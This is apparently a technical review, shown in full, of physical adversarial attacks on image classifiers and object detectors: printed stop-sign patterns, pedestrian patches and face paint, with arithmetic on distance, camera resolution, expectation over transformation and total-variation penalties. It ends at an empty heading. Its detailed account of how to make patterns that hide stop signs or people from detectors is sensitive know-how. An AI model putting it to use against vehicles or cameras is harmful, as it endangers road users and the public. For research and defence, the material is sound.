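The fast gradient sign attack on the classifier worked better from further away, contrary to the claim that distance weakens attacks. Its destruction rate fell from 70% to 22% as distance increased. Lu and colleagues noted that the perturbations made against the classifier were generally coarser than those made against YOLO, and easier to see from a distance. They concluded that a perturbation may be most effective at one particular distance, which need not be the nearest. The sample was small, since the percentages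 match 14 of 20 signs and 2 of 9. Even so, the result fits the optics, because a coarse pattern keeps its contrast at a distance where a fine one loses it.

### The first drive-by test

For a more realistic test, the team printed clean and perturbed signs on 34-by-44-inch posters, cut them out and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times with a webcam on the windscreen and YOLO running in the car at two frames per second. YOLO rarely misread the perturbed signs. They describe only one case, in which YOLO labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and a stop sign in all the others, and they attribute this to low resolution and ordinary detector error.

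They gave no frame counts or speeds. At 10 m/s, for example, two frames per second means one picture every 5 m, so each approach would have supplied few pictures to vote on. YOLO also detected all the printed signs, perturbed or not, later than it detected an ordinary stop sign. Lu and colleagues suggested that the camera never came close enough to record the perturbation before the sign left the view. If so, a sharper camera might have recorded more of it.

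Lu and colleagues acknowledged that their attack was also weak. They tried to push all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, including box positions, when they needed only to lower the score for "stop sign". They also computed each perturbation for a single picture, without accounting for other views. The experiments show that existing methods, used unchanged, did not reliably hide a sign from a moving camera. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could build a pattern that works from most viewpoints.

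### Objects that fool a classifier from many angles

OpenAI replied within about a week in *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), conceding that ordinary adversarial examples break easily. In its example, a classifier labeled a perturbed picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". On a picture 299 pixels wide, that is 0.6 pixels. Much of the fragility that Lu and colleagues saw could therefore come from tiny changes of scale and alignment, which happen long before distance removes the detail. OpenAI also showed pictures it had designed to survive such changes.

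In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated views. They made adversarial versions of 1,000 photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. They tested each version under 1,000 random changes of size, rotation, brightness, position and noise. On average, the classifier gave the attacker's label 96.4% of the time. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated three-dimensional objects.

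They also 3D-printed two adversarial objects and took 100 photographs of each while walking around it. The classifier labeled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in two. It labeled the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in ten. It classified unperturbed prints of both objects correctly every time. This shows that an adversarial pattern can work from many viewpoints, at least against a classifier.

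The range of distances was much narrower than the range of angles, though. The simulated objects could turn in any direction, but their distance from the camera varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, a factor of 1.2. In the flat pictures, size varied by a factor of about 1.6. By comparison, a sign appears four times as large to a car's camera at 10 m as at 40 m. The team's announcement, labsix's *Physical objects that fool neural nets*, describes objects that fool networks "no matter how the objects are looked at", which goes beyond the distances they designed for. Athalye and colleagues also found that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation. They judged some of their examples imperceptible, but others were noticeable.

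### Close cropping and the size of the cells

Meanwhile, Eykholt and colleagues had built stop signs that fooled classifiers on the road. One was a poster that covered the whole face of the sign and looked like a faded stop sign. It fooled a sign classifier from as far away as 40 feet (12 m). According to *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, it also fooled the classifier in every frame tested from a drive-by video. A faint pattern seemed to have fooled a moving camera, which the Illinois group had thought unlikely.

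The Illinois group answered in October with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos through YOLO and Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions and then labels each one. Both detectors found the adversarial signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need significance tests and gave no detection rates.

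They attributed the difference mainly to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped the sign out of each frame and resized it to a standard size before classifying it. This removes most of the effect of distance and tilt, so the classifier receives a sign of about the same size throughout the approach. A detector has to locate the sign itself, and its boxes rarely fit exactly, so the pattern arrives shifted and rescaled. Detectors also use an object's surroundings, which a tight crop removes.

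This is a good reason not to assume that a pattern that fools a classifier will also fool a car. It is weaker evidence that detectors are hard to fool, because Eykholt and colleagues had not designed these signs to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

Cropping also doesn't explain everything because, as Lu and colleagues noted, it cannot restore detail that the camera failed to record. If the poster still worked on crops of images taken from 12 m away, the camera must have recorded its pattern.

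The size of its cells can explain why. The classifier took pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, as both Lu and colleagues and *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) report. If each of those pixels became one cell of the printed poster, then on a 30-inch sign:

cell size = 762 mm / 32 ≈ 24 mm

The previous section's example camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, so at 12 m one pixel covers about 7 mm of the sign. Each cell of the poster is then more than three pixels wide, and the camera records nearly all of its contrast. One pixel would not cover a whole cell until the camera was about 40 m away.

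A perturbation computed on a picture 299 pixels wide would have much finer cells, about 2.5 mm wide on the same sign. At 12 m, each camera pixel would average a square nearly three cells on a side, reducing random noise of 16 levels to about 6. The poster's pattern was faint but coarser than this, so its success at 12 m does not conflict with the loss of fine noise at that distance.

The arithmetic shows that the cells were large enough for the pattern to reach the classifier, but cell size may not be the only reason the poster succeeded where Lu and colleagues' prints had failed. Eykholt and colleagues had also optimised the poster over photographs from many positions and cropped the frames.

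A December 2017 experiment comes closer to isolating the loss of detail. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) halved the resolution of digitally altered pictures and then enlarged them to their original size, which removes fine detail without changing the scale of the sign. Ten pictures each carried a small perturbation computed for that picture alone. The detector missed the stop sign in all ten before the treatment and found it in all ten afterwards. Large patterns computed from many views lost little of their effect. For one such pattern, the detector found the sign in 1 of 110 pictures before the treatment and 8 of 110 afterwards.

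Lu and colleagues suggest that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, while obvious ones work more like shapes that the network recognises. Their explanation of tiny perturbations resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' account of why small changes are enough to fool a network. The test shows that losing detail can undo a small perturbation even when the sign stays the same size, but it does not prove that obvious perturbations work like shapes.

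### Patterns designed to fool detectors

In that December paper, three of the four researchers who had seen little need to worry made printed signs that fooled a detector. They filmed real stop signs as the camera approached, then searched for one pattern that would lower Faster R-CNN's average "stop sign" score across frames from many videos. They penalized differences from an ordinary sign, but this did not keep the changes small. Three patterns worked in edited video. Once printed, two of them fooled the detector only occasionally, while the third and most extreme was more effective.

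They fixed 30-inch prints of this extreme pattern to a real sign and filmed them near a smaller plain sign. Adding together a darker and a brighter print, Faster R-CNN found a stop sign in these numbers of frames:

| Background | Sign | Far | Medium | Near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | Patterned | 0 of 34 | 5 of 25 | 8 of 18 |
| Trees | Plain | 28 of 34 | 25 of 25 | 18 of 18 |
| Sky | Patterned | 14 of 55 | 3 of 26 | 48 of 51 |
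| Sky | Plain | 20 of 51 | 15 of 26 | 45 of 51 |

Against trees, the pattern worked best from far away and worst from nearby, but the voting argument depends on the reverse. Small size alone cannot explain this, because the detector usually found the plain sign, which was even smaller. The background probably contributed, since Lu and colleagues note that the printed sign contrasted poorly with the trees. Against the sky, the pattern had almost no effect at close range.

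In 2018, two other groups reported stronger results. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, attacked Faster R-CNN with EOT and changed only the red part of a stop sign, so that people could still read the white letters. Indoors, they took 15 photographs of each printed sign from 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 m) and from several angles. With one pattern, the detector labelled the sign a person in 87% of the photographs, and in 93% its top answer was not a stop sign. But most of the photographs were taken from 20 feet or less. Beyond that, they took only one photograph of each pattern at each distance, straight on.

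Their outdoor test covered a much longer approach, starting about 200 feet (61 m) away. They put a real stop sign beside each printed one in a car park and drove towards the pair at 5 to 15 mph, filming in 4K with a phone. Across three videos totalling 1,217 frames, the detector recognised the real sign in every frame and the patterned sign as a stop sign in only one. It was harder to make the detector report a specific wrong object. It labelled the "person" sign a person in 190 of 405 frames and usually detected nothing in the rest.

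Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, designed a poster and a pair of stickers against a newer version of YOLO. They filmed from 30 feet (9 m) until the sign left the view, and counted the frames in which the detector missed it:

| Pattern | Place | Missed by YOLO v2 | Missed by Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
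| Stickers | Indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Poster | Outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Stickers | Outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |

They computed the patterns against YOLO only, so the last column shows how well the attack carried over to a different detector. The table gives no rates for a clean sign under the same conditions, so these figures are harder to interpret than those from the car park.

The development of this attack is consistent with the optics. Eykholt and colleagues found that the pixelated look of the first perturbations lowered the success rate, especially as the camera moved away. Penalising total variation, the differences between adjacent pixels, made the patterns smoother and effective at longer range. The attack still failed when distance, poor light or a sharp angle left only the sign's shape, general colour and lettering visible. The researchers suggested that an attack for those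 conditions might have to change the sign's apparent shape.

These results disprove the idea that a printed pattern cannot fool a detector over a range of distances. They provide much less evidence about detectors that the attacker has not studied. When Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on 15 indoor photographs of one pattern, six found a stop sign in every photograph. The count somewhat overstates how often the attack failed, because it treats any stop-sign box as a failure of the attack, even if the detector also gave a wrong label.

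### Voting over frames

A vote strengthens whichever answer is more common. Suppose a car votes over five frames and the detector misses the sign independently in each with probability p. The vote misses the sign when at least three frames do:

P(vote misses) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Outdoors, the stickers made Faster R-CNN miss the sign in 18.9% of frames. At that rate, the vote would miss it about 5% of the time. The poster made YOLO miss the sign in 72.5% of frames, and at that rate the vote would miss it about 87% of the time, which is worse than not voting. In the car park videos, only one of 1,217 frames was correct, so no vote of this kind could have given the right answer.

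Real frames are not independent. Lu and colleagues themselves observed in July 2017 that ordinary detector errors are quite random while adversarial effects are quite consistent. Voting across frames removes random errors well but may do little about a pattern that fools the detector over a long stretch of road. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) similarly reports that object tracking, which links detections from frame to frame, makes an attack harder, but that carefully built examples can still succeed.

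It also matters when the correct frames occur. In *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues reported that YOLO and Faster R-CNN detected a stickered sign only from about 3 to 4 feet (roughly 1 m) away, too late for a car to react. A car travelling at 30 mph and braking at 5 m/s² needs about 18 m to stop, even if it brakes immediately. The videos in Eykholt and colleagues' 2018 paper began 9 m from the sign, so they don't show whether such a car would have detected it in time. Of these tests, only the car-park test clearly began beyond that stopping distance, and its car was moving slowly.

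None of the videos tested what a complete driving system would have done. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) objects to the whole scenario on different grounds, pointing out that an attacker could more easily put a bag over the sign or knock it down, and that cars have to cope with missing signs in any case.

### The form of the claim that survives

The July 2017 claim holds for faint, fine perturbations computed for a single view. These depend on exact pixel values, a slight enlargement can undo them, and distance removes much of what remains. None of the successful attacks on detectors used this kind of perturbation.

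An attacker who knows the detector can make it miss a sign for most of the camera's approach by using a coarse, strong pattern optimised over many views. The wider claim that a moving camera protects a detector from any printed pattern is therefore false. Wei and colleagues note that such patterns are very noticeable on the plain surface of a traffic sign.

It is less certain whether a pattern can be coarse enough for the camera, too faint for people to notice, and still fool a detector. The closest evidence comes from weaker versions of the ShapeShifter patterns, which stayed nearer to the sign's normal red. In indoor photographs, they kept "stop sign" from being the detector's top prediction 13% to 53% of the time, compared with 73% to 93% for the stronger versions. Because of these poor results, Chen and colleagues left the weaker versions out of the drive-by test. They describe their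 perturbations as overt and think a person would probably notice them.

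## Patterns built to survive a range of distances

Since 2018, researchers have tried to widen the range of distances over which printed patterns fool detectors. Some simulate the camera more closely, some combine patterns for near and far viewing in one design, and some build the pattern from larger areas of even colour. Most of this work builds on expectation over transformation (EOT), the method Athalye and colleagues used to make their 3D-printed turtle.

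### Averaging over simulated views

For a targeted attack on a classifier, EOT searches for an altered object x′ that solves:

maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))], subject to E[d(t(x′), t(x))] ≤ ε

Here t is a simulated view, drawn at random from a chosen range of sizes, angles and lighting, and E is the average over those views. P is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's label y, and d measures how different the altered object looks from the original x in the same view. The limit ε therefore applies to the object's appearance in the simulated view, not to the values in the file.

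A hiding attack with a patch p usually drops the limit. If s is the score that the detector gives the object, the problem becomes:

minimise E[s(t(p))]

Software cannot average over every possible view, so at each step it samples some views, computes the gradient for each and changes the pattern in the average direction.

This averaging favours coarse structure, because near and far views both contribute to the gradient for wide stripes, while far views contribute little to the gradient for narrow ones. With the example camera from the earlier calculations, stripes with a 24 mm cycle keep about 90% of their contrast at 10 m after averaging within each pixel, 64% at 20 m and almost none at 40 m. Stripes with a 240 mm cycle keep at least 98% at all three distances. The gradient for each set of stripes shrinks by the same factor as its contrast. If the network were equally sensitive to both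 sets, the wide stripes would have an average weight of 0.99 across the three distances and the narrow ones 0.51.

Small shifts weaken fine detail further. The slight enlargement that made OpenAI's adversarial cat picture fail moved parts of it by up to 0.6 pixels. That is 30% of a cycle for stripes that repeat every two pixels, enough to put many light stripes where the attack needed dark ones, but only 1.5% of a cycle for stripes that repeat every 40 pixels. Over many slightly different views, the gradients for fine stripes largely cancel, while those for coarse stripes add up.

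A pattern that works well on average can also fail at one distance. Suppose a detector reports a sign whenever its score exceeds 0.5. One pattern lowers the score to 0.1 at two distances but leaves it at 0.9 at a third, for an average of 0.37. Another lowers it to 0.45 at all three. Optimizing with EOT favors the first pattern because its average is lower, although only the second hides the sign at all three distances.

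### Penalties for fine detail and unprintable colours

Attackers often add penalties that steer the search towards patterns a printer and camera can reproduce. As Bagley and colleagues recount, Sharif and colleagues introduced the two most common ones with their eyeglass frames. The first is total variation, which adds up the differences between adjacent pixels:

TV = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²]

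Here p(i,j) is the value of the pixel in column i and row j. Consider two patterns of 16 pixels, in which 0 is black and 1 is white:

```
A          B
0 1 0 1    0 0 1 1
1 0 1 0    0 0 1 1
0 1 0 1    1 1 0 0
1 0 1 0    1 1 0 0
```

Each pixel is compared only with its neighbours to the right and below, where they exist. In A, nine pixels differ from both neighbours and contribute √2 each, and six differ from their only neighbour and contribute 1 each, for a total of 18.7. In B, one pixel contributes √2 and six contribute 1 each, for a total of 7.4. Both patterns are half black and half white, but a camera pixel that covered a two-by-two block would record A as uniform grey and B at full contrast.

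Fading A to 40% of its contrast would also lower its total to about 7.4. The attacker therefore minimises a weighted sum of total variation and the detector's score, so that simply fading the pattern away brings no benefit. The total variation penalty mainly discourages patterns that keep switching between light and dark. It does not penalise sharp edges as such, since a row with values 0, 0, 1, 1 has the same total as a row that rises gradually from 0 to 1.

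The second penalty is a printability score, which grows as the pattern's colours move away from those the printer can reproduce and the camera can record. In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a simpler rule, capping the saturation of every pixel, because they found that printers reproduce muted colours more accurately.

### Simulating the camera

EOT prepares a pattern only for the views that the software simulates. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022) simulated the usual rotations and colour changes. They also added blur to imitate a shaking car camera, and lower resolution to make the pattern work over varying distances.

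They also made the simulated sign small in a fifth of the views, with a width 1% to 10% of the picture's. In the rest, its width was 10% to 50% of the picture's. When the sign is small, the gradient gives little guidance and training may not settle on a pattern, but including some small signs made the pattern more effective from far away.

These proportions still favour close views. For the example camera, a 0.75 m sign fills 10% of the picture's width at about 6.5 m. Four-fifths of the simulated views would therefore show the sign closer than that, and one-fifth would cover distances from 6.5 m to 65 m. All these distances would be longer for a camera with a narrower field of view.

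The simulated surroundings matter too, since detectors use them to recognise objects. Zhao and colleagues placed their simulated stop signs on poles beside roads instead of on random backgrounds. In tests facing the sign from 5 to 25 m away, this raised the average success rate of their hiding attack from 31% to 53% against YOLO v3 and from 43% to 67% against Faster R-CNN.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, blame the poor performance of earlier patterns at medium and long range mainly on the way software simulates distance. Most methods simply shrink the pattern to fit the smaller person in the picture. The result looks less and less like a real photograph as the simulated distance grows. Cheng and colleagues replaced the shrinking with a model of what happens to the light, in three steps:

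1. Air mixes the object's colour with that of the sky. At distance d, the colour becomes I·e^(−βd) + S·(1 − e^(−βd)), where I is the original colour, S is the sky's colour and β depends on how hazy the air is.
2. The camera blurs the picture twice, first by averaging over small circles, like the optical filter in front of a sensor, and then over squares, like the sensor's pixels. Relative to the object, both blurs widen in proportion to distance.
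3. The camera's software adjusts sharpness, contrast and colour.

Cheng and colleagues fitted the model's 15 adjustable values to photographs of 45 printed pictures, taken at seven distances from 4 to 40 m over five days. On nine other pictures, the model's error stayed at about 0.11 across the distances, while the error from simply shrinking the pictures rose from about 0.11 to 0.16.

Adding more random variation did not have the same benefit. Cheng and colleagues used an older method to train three patterns, with random changes of colour and noise at one, three and ten times the normal strength. The average success rates in physical tests were 22%, 10% and 8%. Strong random noise makes the attacker's problem harder without making the simulation more like a distant view.

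### Near and far patterns in one design

Even with an accurate simulation, the pattern that works best nearby may differ from the one that works best far away. Zhao and colleagues therefore gave each distance range its own area of a poster. They used this design for an appearing attack, which made a detector report a stop sign that was not there.

The design relies on the structure of YOLO v3, which runs separate searches for large, medium and small objects and reports an object if any search finds it. The search for small objects is the easiest to fool because it depends on the fewest pixels. The whole poster looks small enough to trigger this search from far away, but only its centre does from nearby. Zhao and colleagues therefore optimised the whole poster on views in which it looked small and only its centre on views in which it looked large.

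On a cloudy day, the 60 cm poster produced a false stop sign in more than 98% of frames at 5 to 10 m from every angle tested. From straight on, the rate stayed above 80% out to 25 m. In bright sun, it dropped quickly beyond 15 m, which the researchers attribute to reflections. They tested the techniques separately only for the hiding attack, so the results do not show how much the nesting contributed.

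Cheng and colleagues separated near and far patterns by level of detail instead of area. Suppose lightening a large block lowers the detector's score nearby, but darkening it lowers the score far away. The gradients from the two distances roughly cancel, so EOT makes little progress. The attacker can instead darken the block overall for the far view and add fine stripes for the near view. From far away, the camera's loss of detail helps the attacker, because the stripes average out to the overall shade and don't disturb the far pattern.

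They encouraged this division in two ways. For near views, they applied only a smaller crop of the pattern, which reduced those views' influence on its overall layout. They also trained first mostly on far views and then mostly on near ones, penalizing changes to the coarse components in the second stage.

The quantity they minimised was a sum over simulated distances and pictures:

L = Σ (λ₁ × average confidence + λ₂ × average overlap)

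The averages cover the boxes that correctly mark a person. Overlap measures how well each box fits, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two terms. Because this is still a sum, a large gain at one distance can outweigh a failure at another.

In the physical tests, people held a printed patch 72 cm by 50 cm in front of YOLOv5 at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The researchers took about 30 pictures at each distance and repeated the test with three people in three places. The average success rates were:

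| Pattern | Average over seven distances |
|---|---|
| Random coloured blocks | 5% |
| Optimised without either improvement | 22% |
| With the camera simulation | 65% |
| With the simulation and the near-far techniques | 74% |

Most of the gain therefore came from simulating distance properly. The final pattern also averaged 76% at eight distances it had not been optimised for, and 68% and 72% through two other phone cameras. On clothing seen from the front and back, the method averaged 76%, against 37% for an earlier adversarial garment and almost zero for ordinary clothes.

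### Patches made of larger areas

Bagley and colleagues made coarse structure part of the pattern itself. Their patches consist of superpixels, which are irregular areas of uniform colour. A standard algorithm called SLIC forms them by grouping pixels that are close together and similar in colour. It measures the difference between a pixel and the centre of a group as:

D = √(ω × D_position² + D_colour²)

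A larger ω gives more compact areas. Each area then takes the average colour of its pixels, which prevents rapid changes within areas but allows sharp edges between them.

Earlier researchers fixed the areas before training. Bagley and colleagues recalculated them during training, so the boundaries could move as the pattern changed. If an area contains 50 pixels, changing the colour of one pixel shifts the colour of the whole area by only a fiftieth as much. The gradient for the area is the average of the gradients for its pixels, so gradients in opposite directions cancel.

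Patches that were too coarse, with fewer than about 1,000 areas, had little effect on the detector. Their effect increased sharply at around 1,000 areas and then levelled off. On a hypothetical square patch 400 mm wide, 1,000 areas would average about 13 mm across, the width that one pixel of the example camera covers at about 21 m. The better of the two patches tested had 3,600 areas, which would average about 7 mm across at this size, the width one pixel covers at about 11 m.

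They compared the patches on photographs of people, using YOLOv2 and adding the patches digitally. The older patch is one that Thys and colleagues published in 2019 and that later papers often use for comparison. Average precision was as follows, with lower figures meaning a stronger attack:

| Patch | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Random pixels | 92.2% |
| Older patch | 25.0% |
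| Older method without the printability penalty | 44.6% |
| Areas formed only after training | 30.6% |
| Superpixel patch with 4,000 areas | 22.2% |
| Superpixel patch with 3,600 areas | 16.3% |

The score without a patch is 100% by definition, because Bagley and colleagues treated the detector's own output on clean pictures as correct. Forming the areas after training gave a worse result than the older patch, which suggests that the areas have to be part of the search from the start.

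The superpixel patches' advantage over the older patch is less certain than it appears in the table. Removing the printability penalty should not weaken a patch that is never printed, yet the version trained without the penalty scored almost 20 points worse. Training runs may therefore differ by more than the 3 to 9 points that separate the superpixel patches from the older one. Results on other detectors were also mixed, and both superpixel patches did worse than the older patch on one small version of YOLOv5.

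Bagley and colleagues used the laboratory test described earlier to measure the effect of distance, which the digital scores do not show. All the trained patches tended to weaken between 2 and 9 m, though erratically. The superpixel patches usually lowered the detector's confidence more than the older patch did. Showing the patches on a screen made the comparisons repeatable but excluded the effect of printing errors. Physical tests on detectors that the patches had not been trained against went poorly enough that Bagley and colleagues left the results out.

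### Why hiding attacks can look stronger from far away

Other hiding attacks seem to improve with distance. When Zhao and colleagues put stickers on a stop sign, the detector missed it in 70% of frames at 10 to 15 m and 89% at 20 to 25 m, averaged over four viewing angles. Their appearing attack instead worked best at close range.

The scoring helps explain the difference. A small, distant object that the detector would have missed anyway counts as a success for a hiding attack but as a failure for an appearing attack, which needs the detector to find something. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline of their hiding attack at close range to the detector's better performance there. They also filmed an unaltered stop sign and found that the viewing angle made little difference to detection, so they credit their method for the attack's success at wide angles.

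Results for the clean object at each distance make it possible to correct for ordinary misses. If the detector misses a share b of clean objects and a share a of patterned ones, the pattern has hidden roughly this share of the objects that the detector would otherwise have found:

(a − b) / (1 − b)

Suppose a detector misses 70% of patterned signs and 2% of clean ones nearby, but 90% of patterned signs and 80% of clean ones far away. The adjusted rates are 69% nearby and 50% far away, so the pattern is less effective at a distance. The formula assumes that a pattern never helps the detector find an object it would have missed. Filming both versions in matching frames would make this assumption largely unnecessary.

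Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, give clean and patterned results side by side. They designed clothing to hide pedestrians from raised roadside cameras. In one simulated test, the person was 8 to 12 m from the camera, in different weather. Two of their patterns gave these results, with the adjusted rates calculated from the formula above:

| Weather | Missed without a pattern | Missed with pattern made against YOLO v2 | Adjusted | Missed with pattern made against Faster R-CNN | Adjusted |
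|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny day | 5.6% | 41.7% | 38% | 32.9% | 29% |
| Fog | 26.4% | 69.4% | 58% | 55.6% | 40% |
| Clear night | 30.6% | 79.2% | 70% | 54.2% | 34% |

The first pattern did work much better at night. The second pattern's raw rate rose by 21 points between day and night, but its adjusted rate rose by only 5. Most of its apparent improvement came from the detector, which performed worse in the dark even without the pattern.

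A test on Sparse4D-v3, a detector that combines several cameras and successive frames, shows this even more clearly. The detector failed 36.0% of the time without any attack. Two older patterns had almost no effect, with failure rates of 36.2%, though that figure alone would suggest moderate success. Huang and colleagues' pattern scored 65.8%, or 47% after adjusting for the failure rate without an attack.

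They also filmed people walking from 5 to 30 m away, with a surveillance camera mounted 5 m above the ground. In good light, detectors reliably found people in ordinary clothes over each detector's normal range. The patterned clothing kept the confidence of YOLO v2 and v3 mostly below the threshold of 0.5, and YOLOv5 only occasionally detected the wearers correctly. Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based Deformable DETR were more accurate at close range but got worse at medium and long range. In poor light, the detectors' reliable range for ordinary clothes shrank by 2 to 5 m, so failures in those last few meters are weak evidence that the pattern works.

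The camera had 1,920 pixels across an 87.6-degree view, which gives a focal length of about 1,000 pixels. A person 1.7 m tall would be about 57 pixels tall at 30 m. If software then shrank the full frame to 416 pixels across, the input size that Huang and colleagues list for their experiments, the person would be only about 12 pixels tall. An image that small gives a detector little detail to use, whatever the person is wearing.

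Comparing a pattern with a clean sign does not fully establish whether the pattern survives distance, because even a weak pattern can hide a sign that the detector barely detects. Suppose the detector gives a clean sign a score of 0.95 nearby and 0.60 far away, with a detection threshold of 0.5. A pattern that lowers the score by 0.30 nearby fails to hide the sign. If distance halves the pattern's effect to 0.15, the far score still drops to 0.45 and the sign is hidden. The success rate rises from 0% to 100% even though the pattern's effect has halved and the detector finds the clean sign at both distances. The success rate is the right measure of whether the attack works, but the scores, which Bagley and colleagues reported, are more informative about whether the pattern survives distance.

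### The distances that papers test

Researchers use "distance" to mean very different things. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, count 1 to 1.5 m as moderate. Cheng and colleagues stopped at 41 m because their detectors no longer found ordinary pedestrians reliably beyond that. The last column below shows how much of the object's surface one pixel of the example camera would cover at the longest distance:

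| Work | Object | Distances | Width covered by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | Person | 1–1.5 m | 0.9 mm |
| Bagley and colleagues | Cardboard figure | 2–9 m | 5 mm |
| Zhao and colleagues | Stop sign | 1–25 m | 15 mm |
| Jia and colleagues | Traffic signs | 1–30 m | 18 mm |
| Huang and colleagues | Person | 5–30 m | 18 mm |
| Cheng and colleagues | Person | 3.5–41 m | 25 mm |

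The researchers used different cameras, so the last column compares only the distances, not the detail each camera recorded. At 1.5 m, even a pattern with 2 mm cells would reach the example camera almost intact, so success at that range is little evidence that the pattern would work across a street.

How far a pattern needs to work depends on its purpose. Zhao and colleagues cite a braking distance of 20 m for a car travelling at 60 km/h on a dry road, so an attack that hides a stop sign only within the last few metres comes too late. Jia and colleagues make a similar point about an earlier attack with a range of 5 m, which a moving car covers in less than half a second. A pattern meant to fool a camera at a doorway could work with a much shorter range.

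### The price of surviving distance

The patterns that work over the longest ranges are large. Huang and colleagues' clothing pattern covers about 85% of the body, and Cheng and colleagues' patch is about as wide as a person's torso. Zhao and colleagues tested how much of a stop sign their stickers had to cover, using 10,000 digital pictures for each size. The success rate reached about 90% when the stickers covered a fifth of the sign and 97% when they covered a quarter. The team chose sizes in that range because larger stickers would be easier to notice.

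Coarse patterns survive the camera's averaging, but they also need enough contrast for the network to respond to them despite changing light, shadows and sensor noise. Yan and colleagues penalise patches whose colours vary too little, because too much smoothing would weaken the attack.

People can see such patterns for much the same reason cameras can. One pixel of the example camera covers about 2 arcminutes, or a thirtieth of a degree, and a person with normal eyesight can distinguish details of about 1 arcminute. Someone standing beside the camera could make out any cell large enough to fill a pixel, if it had enough contrast. The telephoto camera from the earlier example covers about half an arcminute per pixel, so it could record cells too small for that person to distinguish, although anyone walking past the sign would still see them.

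## What "stealthy" means for a pattern that can be seen

Researchers often call a pattern stealthy even though anyone nearby can see it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 papers on physical attacks. Twenty of them stressed that their attack looked natural or stealthy, but 11 of those 20 reported no experiment to support the claim. Researchers also disagree about what the word means. Eykholt and colleagues designed their road-sign stickers to pass as ordinary vandalism, but *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) lists the same stickers as not stealthy because people can see them.

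### Four meanings of stealth

The word can refer to at least four properties:

- **Imperceptible:** a person who looks at the object does not notice the pattern.
- **Inconspicuous:** people see the pattern but find nothing suspicious about it.
- **Natural-looking:** the pattern resembles something familiar, such as rust, a shadow or a cartoon.
- **Undetected by software:** a program that checks pictures for attacks does not flag it.

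A pattern can have one of these properties and lack another. A realistic picture of a cat looks natural but would be conspicuous on a stop sign. Near-infrared light is imperceptible to people but leaves unusual colours in a camera's picture. Kühr and colleagues propose software to detect them.

An attack can also succeed without being stealthy to people. Artists such as Adam Harvey have used computer vision dazzle, a style of make-up and asymmetric hair, to hide faces from detection software. It covers or recolours the features that the software relies on. It defeated some common face detectors, though it is less effective against newer software. But it draws people's attention, so a guard watching a security monitor can easily spot the wearer in a crowd.

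*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) tests a recent counterpart, face paint in patterns optimised against face-recognition networks. Twenty volunteers wore the paint in five poses and at two distances. The pattern that had worked best in simulation also worked best on real faces, and several volunteers could no longer unlock their phones with Face ID. A random pattern had little effect, so the paint worked because of its design. However, stripes or chevrons across a face would still attract attention in the street.

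### Comparing the eye with the camera

Pixels per degree show how much finer the eye's resolution is than the example camera's. Near the middle of its picture, the camera with 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees has:

1,663 × tan 1° ≈ 29 pixels per degree

A person with normal (20/20) eyesight could make out a 24 mm cell from about 83 m, while the same cell fills one of the camera's pixels at 40 m. Normal eyesight can resolve one arcminute, which corresponds to 60 pixels per degree. The camera has 1,920 pixels across 60 degrees, so it averages 32 pixels per degree, with more towards the edges of its flat sensor than in the middle.

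The figure of 60 pixels per degree is probably too low for many people. In *Resolution limit of the eye*, Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025) slid a screen along rails to find the finest pattern that each of 18 people could see. The average for black-and-white patterns was 94 pixels per degree, and some people reached 120. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* gives an upper limit of 60 cycles per degree, which equals 120 pixels per degree because each cycle needs two pixels.

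For yellow-violet patterns, the average in Ashraf and colleagues' study fell to 53. The example camera also does worse on coloured patterns.

These limits apply to high-contrast patterns that people look at directly. Ten degrees away from the point of gaze, the limit for black-and-white patterns was 2.3 times lower, or about 41 pixels per degree. At 20 degrees, the median was 22, which is below the camera's 29. The camera can therefore record detail that a driver would miss when seeing a sign from the corner of an eye, though the driver could see it by glancing at the sign.

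### Zoom lenses and faint shading

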